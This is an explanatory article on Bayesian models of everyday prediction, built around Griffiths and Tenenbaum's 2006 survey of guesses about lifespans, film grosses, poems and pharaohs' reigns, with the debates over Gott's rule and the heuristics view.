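# Everyday predictions and Bayesian inference: what people's guesses about lifespans and box-office takings show about human judgement

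## Two views of how people judge uncertain quantities

In psychology, everyday prediction means guessing a total from a part, such as how long a man will live given his age today, or how much a film will earn given its takings so far. The topic belongs to the psychology of judgement and borders on epistemology, since the known figure never settles the answer and a sensible person still has to give one. Much of the research goes back to *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a short 2006 paper by the cognitive scientists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum. They begin by asking how much longer we should expect a 60-year-old man to live, and what the final gross will be for a film that has taken $40 million so far.

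Nobody can know for certain how long a man will live or how much a film will earn in total. The man may die next month or live to a hundred, and the film may be in its first week or its last. Most people can still make a reasonable guess. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 350 undergraduates questions of this kind and compared their answers with predictions calculated using the real distribution of each quantity. For most quantities, the median answer was close to the calculated one.

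They offered this as evidence in a long-running disagreement among psychologists. Those who studied perception and memory had often come to treat both as close to ideal statistical reasoning, while those who studied judgement tended to describe it as a set of rough rules that go wrong in predictable ways. Both groups measured people against the same standard, a rule of probability called Bayes' theorem.

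### Bayes' rule in words

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The *prior* is the probability a person assigns to each possibility before observing the case at hand. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observation if a given possibility were true. The rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each possibility, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%. The result is the *posterior*, the belief the person should hold after the observation.

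*Bayesian models of cognition*, an introductory chapter by Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum, illustrates this with a coughing friend who might have a cold, stomach flu or lung cancer. The chapter gives no figures, so the ones below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. They describe 1,000 people, each of whom has exactly one of the three illnesses.

| Illness | People who have it (prior) | Share of them who cough (likelihood) | People who cough | Share of all coughers (posterior) |
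|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 750 | 3 in 5 | 450 | 90% |
| Stomach flu | 240 | 1 in 6 | 40 | 8% |
| Lung cancer | 10 | all | 10 | 2% |

Lung cancer fits the cough best, because everyone who has it coughs. It is still the least probable explanation, because so few people have it. The cough raises its probability only from 1% to 2%.

Strong evidence can overturn a prior, and Bayes' rule determines how strong it has to be. Griffiths and colleagues imagine a box of two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in a row. The odds are now about 357 to 1 that it is the biased coin. If the box had instead held 1,000 coins, only one of them biased, the same ten heads would leave the odds at nearly three to one in favour of a fair coin.

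For the man of 60, the possibilities are all the ages at which he might die. The prior is the share of men who die at each age. The likelihood is the probability of coming across him at 60 if he will die at a given age, and it is zero for any age below 60. The posterior gives a probability for each age from 60 upwards. Because the answer must be a single number, Griffiths and Tenenbaum use the *posterior median*, the value that the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. For the film that has taken $40 million, the posterior median is about $60 million.

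### Perception and memory as near-optimal inference

Vision poses a problem of this kind. The light that reaches the eye from a shirt depends on both the colour of the cloth and the colour of the light falling on it, and the eye receives only the two combined. Griffiths and colleagues liken the task to solving *y* = *a* × *b* for *a* when only *y* is known, which logic alone cannot do. Yet people see a white shirt as white both at noon and under a lamp. On a Bayesian account, they can do this because some surfaces and some kinds of illumination are much more common than others, and a visual system with the right priors about both will usually arrive at the right colour.

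The corresponding argument about memory came from John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, who called his method *rational analysis*. Anderson had spent some fifteen years on cognitive architectures, which are computer models of how thought works. In *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* (1988), he argued that the findings cited in favour of particular architectures revealed a lot about the world but very little about the mind, so he proposed to start with the world. He assumed that the cognitive system always operates to make the organism's behaviour as well adapted as possible, and called this the "principle of rationality". He treated the principle as an empirical hypothesis, to be judged by how well theories built on it predict what people do. He did not derive it from evolution, because evolution often does not optimise anything.

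The method has six steps. The theorist states the goals of the system, builds a formal model of the environment it has adapted to, and assumes as little as possible about its computational limits. The theorist then derives the best possible behaviour from these, compares it with the experimental literature and, if the two do not match, revises the assumptions and repeats the process.

Anderson's main example was memory. He compared it to a library search, in which the query never fully determines which book the reader wants, so the best a system can do is assign each item a probability of being the one needed. The system must balance the loss from missing a needed item against the loss from fetching an unneeded one. The best policy is to check memories in order of probability, starting with the most probable, and stop when the expected loss from skipping the next one falls below the expected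 loss from checking it. If a miss is nine times as bad as a useless retrieval, for instance, the search should stop at items with less than a one-in-ten chance of being needed. Anderson proposed that the mind makes a Bayesian estimate of that chance from the history of the memory's use and the cues present at the moment. He could not record when each of a person's memories proved useful, so he borrowed a statistical model of library loans and used it to derive the general form of the curves by which memory improves with practice and fades with time.

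Anderson applied the same approach to categorisation, causal inference and problem solving in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). The approach differs from others in the source of its predictions. Anderson explained in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991) that the theorist derives them from the statistics of the world people live in and needs no theory of how the mind is built.

The model of the environment is the vulnerable part. Library loans are only a proxy for the demands on memory in everyday life, and a theorist who may revise the assumptions after seeing the data can move the optimum closer to the data. Anderson answered that assumptions about the outside world can at least be checked independently. Lifespans and film grosses are well suited to such checks, because public records exist for both. Griffiths and Tenenbaum could take their priors from life tables and box-office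 listings before comparing the model with people's replies. They noted that earlier Bayesian work on higher-level thinking had seldom tried this.

### Judgement as the work of heuristics

The other view came from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they held that people assess probabilities and predict values using a few *heuristics*, simple rules that use only part of the relevant information. One rule, representativeness, is to judge by resemblance. Another, availability, is to judge by how easily examples come to mind. In anchoring, people start from a number already at hand and adjust it, usually by too little. Representativeness matters most for the dispute over priors, because how closely a case resembles a type has nothing to do with how common the type is. A person who judged the coughing friend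 by resemblance alone would fear lung cancer first. Psychologists call this error *base-rate neglect*. Kahneman and Tversky had already extended the claim to numerical predictions in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), with examples such as the future value of a stock or a student's grade average, which are similar to the questions about the man and the film.

Tversky and Kahneman called the heuristics "quite useful" in general and compared them with the way people see distance. Distant objects look less sharp than near ones, so sharpness is a fair clue to distance. Someone who relies on it can be right most of the time and still overestimate the distance to a hill on a hazy day. This comparison slightly complicates the contrast that Griffiths and Tenenbaum drew between perception and judgement. Both pairs of researchers took perception as a guide to judgement, but Griffiths and Tenenbaum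 saw in it a system that makes excellent use of poor data, while Tversky and Kahneman saw rules of thumb with characteristic errors.

The two views conflict over a narrower point than their labels suggest, which is whether people use priors, meaning what they already know about how a quantity is distributed. Someone who ignored priors altogether would have no reason to treat a man's age of 60 and a film's takings of $40 million differently, and would extend both figures in the same way. Lifespans and box-office takings have very different distributions, so a person who used priors would extend each figure by a different pattern.

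### What a system computes and how it computes it

A heuristic is a procedure, whereas Bayes' rule, as Anderson, Griffiths and Tenenbaum use it, specifies which answer is best, so the two do not always compete. The vision scientist David Marr drew this distinction, which most of the later arguments rely on, and Anderson credited Marr with changing his view of how to study cognition.

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) uses a supermarket cash register to explain three levels at which a machine can be understood. The most abstract, which he called the *computational* level, concerns what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition is the only operation that fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price.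 The next level concerns how the machine adds. It needs a way of representing numbers and an algorithm for working on them, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The lowest level is the physical device. Different devices can carry out the same algorithm, as when a child with a pencil adds by the same steps as the register.

Marr thought the three levels were only loosely connected, so a fact about one may leave many possibilities open at the others. He also thought the top level was the most neglected. He compared researchers who hope to explain perception from neurons alone with someone who examines feathers to find out how birds fly, but knows no aerodynamics.

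Griffiths and colleagues place Bayesian models at Marr's computational level. They accept that such a model is unlikely to predict, for example, that a response takes 450 milliseconds. The model also does not imply that undergraduates multiply probability distributions in their heads. The film question shows how different the calculation and the mental process can be. For film grosses, the Bayesian prediction is always about one and a half times the takings so far, so $6 million becomes $9 million and $40 million becomes $60 million. A person who had merely picked up the habit of adding half would match these predictions without knowing any probability theory, and so would be using a heuristic to compute the Bayesian answer.

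A good match between people and a Bayesian model therefore cannot show that they reason without heuristics, though it can rule out particular ones. Adding half to the age of the 60-year-old gives a lifespan of 90, which is a poor guess where men who survive infancy live to about 75 on average. Anyone who answers both questions well can't be using that rule for both. People's procedure has to change with the quantity they are predicting, so it has to reflect the prior in some way.

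Errors are often better evidence about people's procedures than successes are, because many procedures could explain answers that agree with the ideal ones equally well. Marr observed that different algorithms for the same task tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. In *Predicting the future as Bayesian inference* (2011), Griffiths and Tenenbaum offer some mechanisms that might lead to a fuller account at the level of algorithms, so they did not regard the original survey as having supplied one.

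### What "near-optimal" means

In this literature an optimal guess is the best one available from the information given, and a near-optimal guess is close to it. Either can be far from the truth. For a film that has taken $40 million so far, the optimal guess of its final total is $60 million. If the prior is right, half of such films will finish above that figure and half below, and about three in ten will pass $80 million. If a film ended on $200 million, someone who guessed $60 million made a good guess but was unlucky, and a guess of $200 million was lucky unless the person knew something more about the film.

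Griffiths and Tenenbaum call people's predictions near-optimal because they are close to a model's predictions, whether or not they match what happened to a particular man or film. The facts of the task fix the prior and likelihood of this *optimal Bayesian model*, and neither is adjusted to fit people's answers. A person can fall short of the model by combining the prior and the observation badly, as Tversky and Kahneman believed people do, or by combining them correctly but starting with the wrong prior. For example, a student who supposed that most men live to 90 would guess too high for the man of 60 even while following Bayes' rule exactly.

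## How a prior becomes a prediction

The appendix to the 2006 paper derives the model. In it, *t* is the amount observed so far, such as a man's age or a film's takings to date, and *T* is the unknown total. To turn a prior for *T* into a single prediction, the model needs a likelihood and a rule for reducing the posterior to one number.

### The likelihood

Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume, "for simplicity", that an observer is equally likely to come across a case at any point in its total duration or extent (the *uniform sampling assumption*). Someone who reads a random line from a ten-line poem has a one in ten chance of landing on line 5, and the chance falls to one in 40 if the poem has 40 lines. In general, the likelihood of observing a value *t* is 1/*T* if the total *T* is at least *t*, and zero if the total is smaller, because a four-line poem, for example, has no line 5.

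Suppose that half of all poems have ten lines and the other half have 40. A friend picks a poem at random, then a random line from it, and reports that it was line 5. The two lengths were equally probable beforehand, but the likelihood of picking line 5 is 1/10 for a short poem and 1/40 for a long one, so the odds are now four to one that the poem is short. If she had reported line 15, the poem would have to be long. The observation therefore rules out every total below *t* and shifts probability towards the smaller totals among those that remain.

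The calculation is the same for quantities that can take any value. The posterior is proportional to the prior divided by *T*, for every *T* from *t* upwards. Only the part of the prior above *t* affects the prediction, so two people who disagree about how many films earn very little can still make the same prediction for a film that has already taken $40 million.

### The choice of a single number

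The model's prediction is the posterior median, which is the guess with the smallest expected absolute error. This error is the average size of the miss when overestimates and underestimates count equally. If a guess at a film's total takings is below the median, the total is more likely to be above the guess than below it. Raising the guess by a dollar brings it a dollar closer to the total if the total is higher, and takes it a dollar further away if the total is lower, so raising it reduces the error on average. For the same reason, lowering a guess that is above the median reduces the average error.

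Applying this rule to every possible value of *t* produces a *prediction function*, which gives the predicted total for each amount observed so far. Its shape depends on the prior. Griffiths and Tenenbaum work through three families of priors, each of which produces a different kind of function.

### Film grosses

Film grosses roughly follow a *power-law distribution*, which has many small values and a few very large ones. The probability of a total *T* is proportional to *T*^(−*γ*), where the exponent *γ* (gamma) determines how quickly large totals become rare. Dividing by *T* simply increases the exponent by one, so the posterior is proportional to *T*^(−(*γ*+1)) from *t* upwards. Adding up all the probability beyond some figure *x* gives a short formula:

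Probability that the total exceeds *x* = (*t*/*x*)^*γ*

The median, where this probability is one half, is *x* = 2^(1/*γ*) × *t*. The prediction is therefore always the same multiple of the amount so far. For films the multiple is about 1.5, which implies that the best-fitting power law has a *γ* of about 1.71. With that *γ*, a film that has taken $40 million so far has about a 21% chance of passing $100 million.

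The multiple is constant because a power law has no typical size. The share of films that go on to double their takings is the same among those that reach $1 million as among those that reach $100 million. A forecaster therefore has no average film to compare with and can use only what the film has already earned.

Because this distribution is so lopsided, choosing the median makes a large difference to the prediction. A forecaster who wanted to minimise the expected squared error, which penalises big misses much more heavily, would use the mean of the posterior instead. For the film that has taken $40 million so far, the mean is about $96 million, because a few possible blockbuster totals raise it. The single most probable total is $40 million, since the posterior is highest at its lower edge, but that would be an odd forecast for a film still in cinemas. The choice matters less for lifespans.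 For a man of 75, the median is about 85 and the mean is about 87.

### Terms of office

The length of time that politicians and monarchs stay in power fits an *Erlang distribution* better. This rises from zero to a peak and then falls off exponentially. In the version that Griffiths and Tenenbaum use, the probability of a total *T* is proportional to *T* × e^(−*T*/*β*), where *β* (beta) is the position of the peak and the average is twice that. Dividing by *T* removes the first factor and leaves a pure exponential decay:

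Probability that the total exceeds *x* = e^(−(*x*−*t*)/*β*)

Setting this to one half gives *x* = *t* + *β* ln 2, or roughly *t* + 0.69*β*. The prediction is the time served so far plus a constant, because under these assumptions the time a ruler has already served gives no information about how much is left. For the reigns of the pharaohs, *β* is about 9.34 years, so the constant is about 6.5 years. A pharaoh who has ruled for one year should rule for about 7.5 years in total, and one who has ruled for 23 years should rule for about 29.5.

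### Lifespans

Male lifespans, leaving out infant deaths, roughly follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, so about two men in three die within 16 years of the average. Dividing this curve by *T* gives no neat formula for the median, so a computer has to find it by numerical integration. It divides the curve's height at each age by that age, discards everything below the man's present age, and finds the age that splits the remaining area in half.

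This gives a predicted lifespan of 71 for a man of 18, and about 76, 85 and 101 for men of 60, 75 and 96. The prediction barely changes while the man is young, starts to rise as he approaches the average lifespan, and then stays a little above his current age. Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe a guess of about 75 as reasonable for a man of 18, 39 or 51. The strict calculation gives the 18-year-old four years less, even though surviving to 18 is no reason to predict a shorter life. The shortfall comes entirely from the uniform sampling assumption, which favours short lives.

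No single rule could cover all three families. Griffiths and Tenenbaum show this with a 10-year-old girl and her 75-year-old grandfather. Multiplying by one and a half, which works for films, would predict that the girl dies at 15 and the grandfather at 112. Adding a constant fails too. Adding ten years is about right for the grandfather but predicts that the girl dies at 20, while adding the 61 years that the bell curve gives the girl predicts that the grandfather lives to 136. The lifespan rule works just as badly for films. It predicts roughly average earnings for any film that has not yet reached the average, so the forecast would be nearly the same for a film that has earned $1 million as for one that has earned $6 million. Under the power law, the forecasts are $1.5 million and $9 million.

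The prior determines how the predicted amount still to come changes as *t* increases. A film's predicted remaining takings grow in proportion to *t*, a pharaoh's remaining reign stays the same length, and a man's remaining life gets shorter.

### Gott's rule

One well-known proposal requires no specific knowledge of the quantity being predicted. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, thought of it while visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it came during the middle half of the Wall's existence. If he was there at the start of that middle half, three quarters of the Wall's history, or 24 years, lay ahead. If he was there at the end, one quarter, or two years and eight months, lay ahead. He told a friend there was a 50% chance that the Wall would stand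 for another two years and eight months to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

Gott (1993) turned this into a general method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. The Copernican principle is that observers should not assume they occupy a privileged position, in this case a privileged moment. The method gives a 95% probability that a thing's remaining lifespan will be between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. For the human species, about 200,000 years old, that means between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The method also gives anything a 50% chance of lasting to at least twice its present age, so its median prediction is always 2*t*.

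In Bayesian terms, Gott's rule assumes a power-law prior with *γ* = 1. The prior is proportional to 1/*T*, and the formula for films then gives 2^(1/1) × *t*, or 2*t*. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys prior, after Harold Jeffreys, who recommended it for positive quantities when nothing is known about their size. Its probabilities do not add up to a finite number, so it is not strictly a probability distribution, but the posterior is. The prior's main attraction is that it favours no particular scale, so the rule predicts a total of twenty minutes for something that has lasted ten minutes so far, and twenty years for something that has lasted ten years.

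Griffiths and Tenenbaum treated Gott's rule, which applies one vague prior to everything, as a rival to their own model. A person who followed the rule would double every figure, predicting total takings of $80 million for the film that has made $40 million so far and a lifespan of 120 for the 60-year-old man.

The physicist Carlton Caves found such results absurd. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) describes a visitor who knocks at the wrong house and learns that a woman inside is celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Caves also considers an excited atom that decays after 20 minutes on average. If it has already lasted 15 minutes, Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting another hour. The real chance is 5%, regardless of how long the atom has already lasted. In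 a third example, a prisoner knows that gas will fill the room 30 minutes after a timer starts, and sees that the timer has reached 20. The rule gives him a two in three chance of having at least ten minutes left, although he knows he has exactly ten.

In each case the observer knows a relevant time scale that the rule doesn't use. Caves argued that most of the things Gott applied the rule to also have such scales, though they are harder to specify. His example was the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gives it a 50% chance of surviving for another 123 years. If a journal faces a constant risk of closing, with an average survival of 60 years, the chance is 13%. A compromise in which the risk declines as the journal ages gives about 31%. None of these figures is obviously right, and Caves did not claim that his own were. They differ because the priors differ, so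 Gott's rule depends on a prior even though it seems not to need one.

Caves also tried to settle the matter with a bet. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, six of which were over ten years old. For each of those six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age at the time, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Under Gott's own rule, Gott would gain $3,000 on average, but he declined. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), a sequel to his first paper, Caves reported that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

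Gott told Physics World that the bet was biased, because his rule applied to a dog picked at random from all 24. He expected his 95% formula to succeed for about 95% of the dogs. He later checked the formula on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared, and found a success rate of 94.55%, with one case still undecided.

Caves accepted the claim about randomly chosen dogs but thought it trivial. If someone lists everything in progress on a given day, about half of the items will be in the first half of their existence and about 95% will be in the middle 95%, whatever the prior. He compared it to a baseball fan announcing that half the people in the stadium are in the first half of their lives. This describes the crowd, but does not mean that any particular person in it has a 50% chance of doubling their age. Someone the fan knows to be 60 is much less likely to do so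 than a baby a few rows away. The test on world leaders has the same limitation. The formula could be right for 95% of all leaders and still do badly for those who have been in power for 30 years.

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland thought Caves had been uncharitable. They point out that Gott offered the rule for cases where no data on longevity exist, and accepted that such data should override it. They ask the reader to imagine two geysers, one that has been spouting for ten minutes and one for years. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers would be surprised to see the old one stop just then, and much less surprised if the new one did. They take this as a sign that age can be evidence of how long something will last, even for someone with no other information.

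They also concede that Gott sometimes ignored his own restriction, for example by inviting readers to forecast the future of their relationships, and that people know at least an upper limit for most real processes. Where people know more, they should replace the prior and keep the rest of the method, which then becomes the one Griffiths and Tenenbaum use. Gott's rule remains a sensible default only for someone who cannot identify any time scale, and Caves agreed on this point.

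### How the observer came across the case

Caves's second objection is to the uniform sampling assumption itself, so it also applies to Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model. Someone who looks at a random moment is twice as likely to find a thing in progress if it lasts twice as long. This adds a factor of *T* to the calculation, which cancels the 1/*T* in the likelihood. The result is the original prior with every total below *t* removed, so the observer has learned only that the total is at least *t*.

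The earlier poem example shows why. The friend chose a poem first and then a line from it. Suppose instead that she cuts up an anthology with equal numbers of ten-line and 40-line poems, puts all the lines in a bag and draws one, which is the fifth line of its poem. Every poem in the book has exactly one fifth line, so the line is equally likely to have come from a short poem or a long one. When she chose the poem first, the same line number gave odds of four to one in favour of a short poem.

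Without the factor of 1/*T*, the power-law prediction becomes 2^(1/(*γ*−1)) × *t*. For films, with *γ* at 1.71, the multiple rises from 1.5 to about 2.66. The table compares the predictions under both assumptions, using the same priors as before.

| Case | Prediction with uniform sampling | Prediction if the total is only known to be at least *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Film that has taken $40 million | $60 million | $106 million |
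| Pharaoh after 1 year | 7.5 years | 15.8 years |
| Pharaoh after 11 years | 17.5 years | 21.3 years |
| Man of 18 | 71.3 years | 75.0 years |
| Man of 60 | 76.4 years | 78.5 years |
| Man of 75 | 84.8 years | 85.8 years |
| Man of 96 | 101.4 years | 101.7 years |

The film forecast rises by more than three quarters, while the forecasts for the two oldest men move by a year or less. The film forecast changes more because its plausible totals span a wider range. A man of 75 will probably die between 75 and 105, and 1/*T* falls by less than a third over that range, so including it in the calculation makes little difference. A film that has taken $40 million might finish on $45 million or $400 million, and 1/*T* falls by a factor of nearly nine over that range. The forecast for the 18-year-old regains the four years it had lost, which suggests that the assumption was wrong for him.

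If film grosses follow the fitted power law, $106 million is the median final gross of all films that reach $40 million. Real takings have a ceiling, but a cut-off at $2 billion would lower the median only to about $98 million. A studio executive who watches every film from its release and makes a forecast each time one passes $40 million should therefore guess around $100 million. The guess of $60 million is best for someone who picks a title from a list of all films, picks a random point in its earnings and happens to land on $40 million, because half of the films selected this way finish above $60 million.

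Caves's argument also changes the prior behind Gott's rule. Under the new formula, a prediction of 2*t* requires *γ* = 2, so the prior must be proportional to 1/*T*² instead of 1/*T*. Monton and Kierland reply that a prior can describe the things in progress now, in which case it already allows for long-lasting things being easier to find. A prior can be read this way when it expresses someone's vague initial opinion. It is harder to read Griffiths and Tenenbaum's priors this way, because they came from a life table and lists of films, which count each life or film once, however long it lasted or however much it earned.

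Monton and Kierland's more useful reply is that the factor of *T* belongs in the calculation only if cases are spread evenly through time and the observer could just as easily have arrived before a case started or after it ended. If all the geysers in a park happen to be active on the day of the visit, the long-lived ones are no easier to find than the others, and uniform sampling is correct. Uniform sampling is also correct whenever someone chooses the case first and then the moment, as the friend did with her poem.

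The questions in the 2006 survey differ in this respect. One asks about a caller who has been on hold for three minutes. The caller has been there from the start and would reach the third minute of any wait that lasts that long, so we learn only that the total is at least three minutes. Monton and Kierland describe a similar case, in which a tour bus takes visitors to see a geyser start and leaves after a fixed number of minutes. The visitors would see the same thing whether the geyser was going to spout for an hour or for years, so they learn nothing about which it will be. Another question asks the reader to assess an insurance case for an 18-year-old man and predict his lifespan. Young men don't apply for insurance at a random point in their lives, and an actuary would look up how long men who reach 18 tend to live.

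A visitor may well arrive at a random moment in a cake's baking, but slow cakes spend longer in the oven, so Caves's factor applies. In the poem question, a friend quotes her favourite line. The factor applies if she compared all the lines she knows, but not if she thought of a favourite poem first and then chose a line from it.

Films are the hardest to classify. In the question, the reader hears about a film without knowing how long it has been running. People hear more about big films than small ones, which is a reason to predict a larger total. But films also tend to earn most of their money early, so someone who hears of one at a random moment in its run is likely to find it near its final total, which is a reason to predict a smaller one. Neither likelihood fits exactly, and the best multiple could reasonably differ from both 1.5 and 2.66.

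We cannot tell from people's answers which assumption they made. Someone who always adds half to a film's takings so far may have the correct prior, with a *γ* of 1.71, and assume uniform sampling. But they would give the same answers if they assumed only that the total is at least *t* and underestimated how common blockbusters are, with a *γ* of 2.71. Any match between people's film predictions and the real distribution of grosses therefore depends on the sampling assumption. Lifespans are a more reliable test, at least for older men, because from age 60 the two assumptions give predictions that differ by little more than two years.

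## The 2006 survey of everyday predictions

Griffiths and Tenenbaum split their 350 undergraduates into two groups. One group, of 208, predicted film grosses, the lengths of poems, lifespans, the reigns of pharaohs and the lengths of marriages. The other, of 142, predicted film run times, terms in the US House of Representatives, baking times for cakes, time on hold on the telephone, and also the lengths of marriages. The students filled in the survey as part of a booklet of unrelated experiments. The researchers told them, "We're interested in your intuitions, so please don't make complicated calculations."

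The film question began, "Imagine you hear about a movie that has taken in 10 million dollars". Students had to predict the film's total takings without knowing how long it had been running. For pharaohs, they had to imagine opening a book on ancient Egypt at a list of reigns and noticing that in 4000 BC a certain pharaoh had been ruling for 11 years. That date is several centuries before the first pharaohs. For Congress, they knew only that a member of the House had served for 15 years.

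For each quantity, the researchers gave each student one of five known figures, chosen at random. One student might read about a film that had taken $1 million and another about a film that had taken $100 million, but no student made two predictions about the same quantity. Each point on the film curve therefore comes from a different set of students.

The researchers collected the records for the priors from public websites between July and December 2003. The table gives the values they used, the records behind each prior, and the number of answers they analysed.

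| Quantity | Values shown to students | Records used for the prior | Approximate shape | Answers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film grosses | $1, 6, 10, 40 and 100 million | 5,302 films | Power law | 174 |
| Poem lengths | Line 2, 5, 12, 32 and 67 | 1,000 poems | Power law | 197 |
| Lifespans | 18, 39, 61, 83 and 96 years | A complete life table | Gaussian | 197 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 1, 3, 7, 11 and 23 years | 126 reigns | Erlang | 191 |
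| Film run times | 30, 60, 80, 95 and 110 minutes | 233 top-ten films, 1998–2003 | Gaussian | 136 |
| Terms in the House | 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 years | 2,150 members since 1945 | Erlang | 130 |
| Cake baking times | 10, 20, 35, 50 and 70 minutes | 619 recipes | Irregular | 126 |
| Time on hold | 1, 3, 7, 11 and 23 minutes | None | Disputed | 158 |
| Marriages | 1, 3, 7, 11 and 23 years | None | Not analysed | None |

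The standard curves describe these records only roughly, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculated the model's predictions from the records themselves.

Before comparing the students with the model, the researchers removed answers that were not numbers and answers smaller than the figure in the question. They removed the most answers, about one in six, from the question about film grosses. Some students may have written down the money still to come instead of the total, which would give too low an answer whenever they expected a film to earn less in future than it had already. The count for time on hold is 158 answers from a group of 142 people who answered once each, so it must be a mistake or reflect an undescribed change in procedure. For the other quantities, each median is based on an average of 25 to 39 answers.

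### The quantities that matched the model

Griffiths and Tenenbaum called the students' judgements "indistinguishable from optimal Bayesian predictions" for lifespans, film run times, film grosses, poem lengths and terms in the House. The match is more impressive because they had not adjusted the model to fit. With two or three adjustable parameters, a modeller can bring a curve close to almost any five points.

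The answers also didn't fit Gott's rule, which doubles whatever has been observed. Under this rule, an 18-year-old man would live to 36 and a 96-year-old man to 192. A member of the House who has served for 31 years would serve for 62 in total, longer than anyone ever has. For films, the rule's predictions are closer to the model's, but the students' median answers were still nearer to the model's.

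The model's film forecasts may not be the best guesses, because films earn most of their money early. Marcus and Davis (2013) argued in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* that the students therefore guessed too high. *The Dark Knight*, for example, took $158 million in its first three days, so nobody heard that it had taken $10 million so far.

The numbers behind the graph are available only for poems. Griffiths supplied them to Marcus and Davis, who printed them in a supplement to their paper. The printed figures are the number of lines people expected after the quoted one, so the totals below add the quoted line's position. The last column shows Gott's rule for comparison.

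| Line quoted | Total length: students | Total length: model | Lines still to come: students | Lines still to come: model | Lines still to come: Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 12 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 32 | 40 | 43 | 8 | 11 | 32 |
| 67 | 95 | 86 | 28 | 19 | 67 |

The predicted totals agree fairly well, but "indistinguishable" is too strong a word for them. The largest relative gap is at line 12, where the students predicted 20 lines and the model 16. The model's figure is probably low there because the collection contains many sonnets, which have 14 lines. Counting only the lines still to come, the students' answer is twice the model's at line 12 and almost 50% larger at line 67.

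Gott's rule does much worse. It predicts two more lines after line 2 and 32 more after line 32, but the students expected eight more in both cases, so they clearly were not doubling the line number.

The students weren't multiplying by any other constant either, as a pure power law would require. Their predicted total is five times the line number at line 2 but only one and a quarter times at line 32. The model's multiple also varies, because the real collection of poems departs from the power law. A student who always expected another nine lines would have come closer than the model to the group's answers for the first four questions. That rule was chosen with hindsight and fails badly at line 67, but it shows that five data points can do little to distinguish a detailed knowledge of poem lengths from a vague sense that most poems are fairly short.

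Cakes were a harder test of detailed knowledge, because their baking times do not follow any of the three standard curves. Cupcakes and fruit cakes need very different times, and recipe writers like round numbers. The students' predictions were still close to those calculated from the 619 recipes. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people can predict accurately even when the prior has no simple form. The result gives their view some support, but about 25 answers at each of five times are not enough to establish whether people know every peak and dip in the distribution. Someone who knew only the usual range for a cake might have done nearly as well.

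### Pharaohs

When predicting the length of a pharaoh's reign, the students added a roughly constant number of years to the time already served. This is the right form for an Erlang prior, but they added too many years.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum suspected that the students were reasoning correctly from a mistaken idea of how long pharaohs ruled. They asked another 35 undergraduates for the typical length of a reign, and the median answer was 30 years. In this version of the Erlang distribution, the median is about 1.68 times *β*, so a median of 30 years gives a *β* of 17.9. The historical records give a *β* of 9.34 and a median reign of just under 16 years, about half what the undergraduates guessed.

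The students' value of *β* raises the constant in the prediction from 6.5 years to 12.4 years.

| Years on the throne so far | Predicted total from the historical records (*β* = 9.34) | Predicted total from the students' belief (*β* = 17.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 years | 13.4 years |
| 3 | 9.5 years | 15.4 years |
| 7 | 13.5 years | 19.4 years |
| 11 | 17.5 years | 23.4 years |
| 23 | 29.5 years | 35.4 years |

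The main survey's answers closely matched the right-hand column. A single figure from 35 people accounted for five medians from a separate set of questions, and the researchers had not chosen that figure to fit the answers. This is good evidence that the error came from the students' beliefs about pharaohs. It is weaker evidence about the shape of their prior, because the follow-up asked only for a typical reign and the researchers assumed the Erlang shape. The word "typical" is also ambiguous. If the 35 students had meant the average, *β* would be 15 and the constant 10.4 years.

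Few undergraduates know much about how long pharaohs reigned, and their answers to this question varied more than their answers to the others. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggested that the students reasoned by analogy. A student might think of modern monarchs, who usually reign until they die, and then shorten the figure because ancient Egyptians died younger. If the student did not shorten it enough, the prediction would have the right form but be too high, as the actual predictions were.

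Tversky and Kahneman would have recognised this as anchoring. The two accounts are compatible here, because the students could have used a heuristic to arrive at a prior and then made a sensible prediction from it.

### Time on hold

Griffiths and Tenenbaum had no records of time on hold to compare with the students' answers. Traditional models of queues assume that long waits become rare exponentially fast, while some newer work suggested a power law, under which very long waits are more common. Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore reversed the procedure. They calculated prediction functions from Gaussian, power-law and Erlang priors, and looked for the prior whose predictions came closest to the students' five medians, measured by the sum of the squared differences.

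The best fit was a power law with a *γ* of 2.43. With that value, the predicted total is always about 1.33 times the wait so far. Someone who has been on hold for three minutes expects to wait another minute, and someone who has been on hold for 23 minutes expects to wait another seven to eight.

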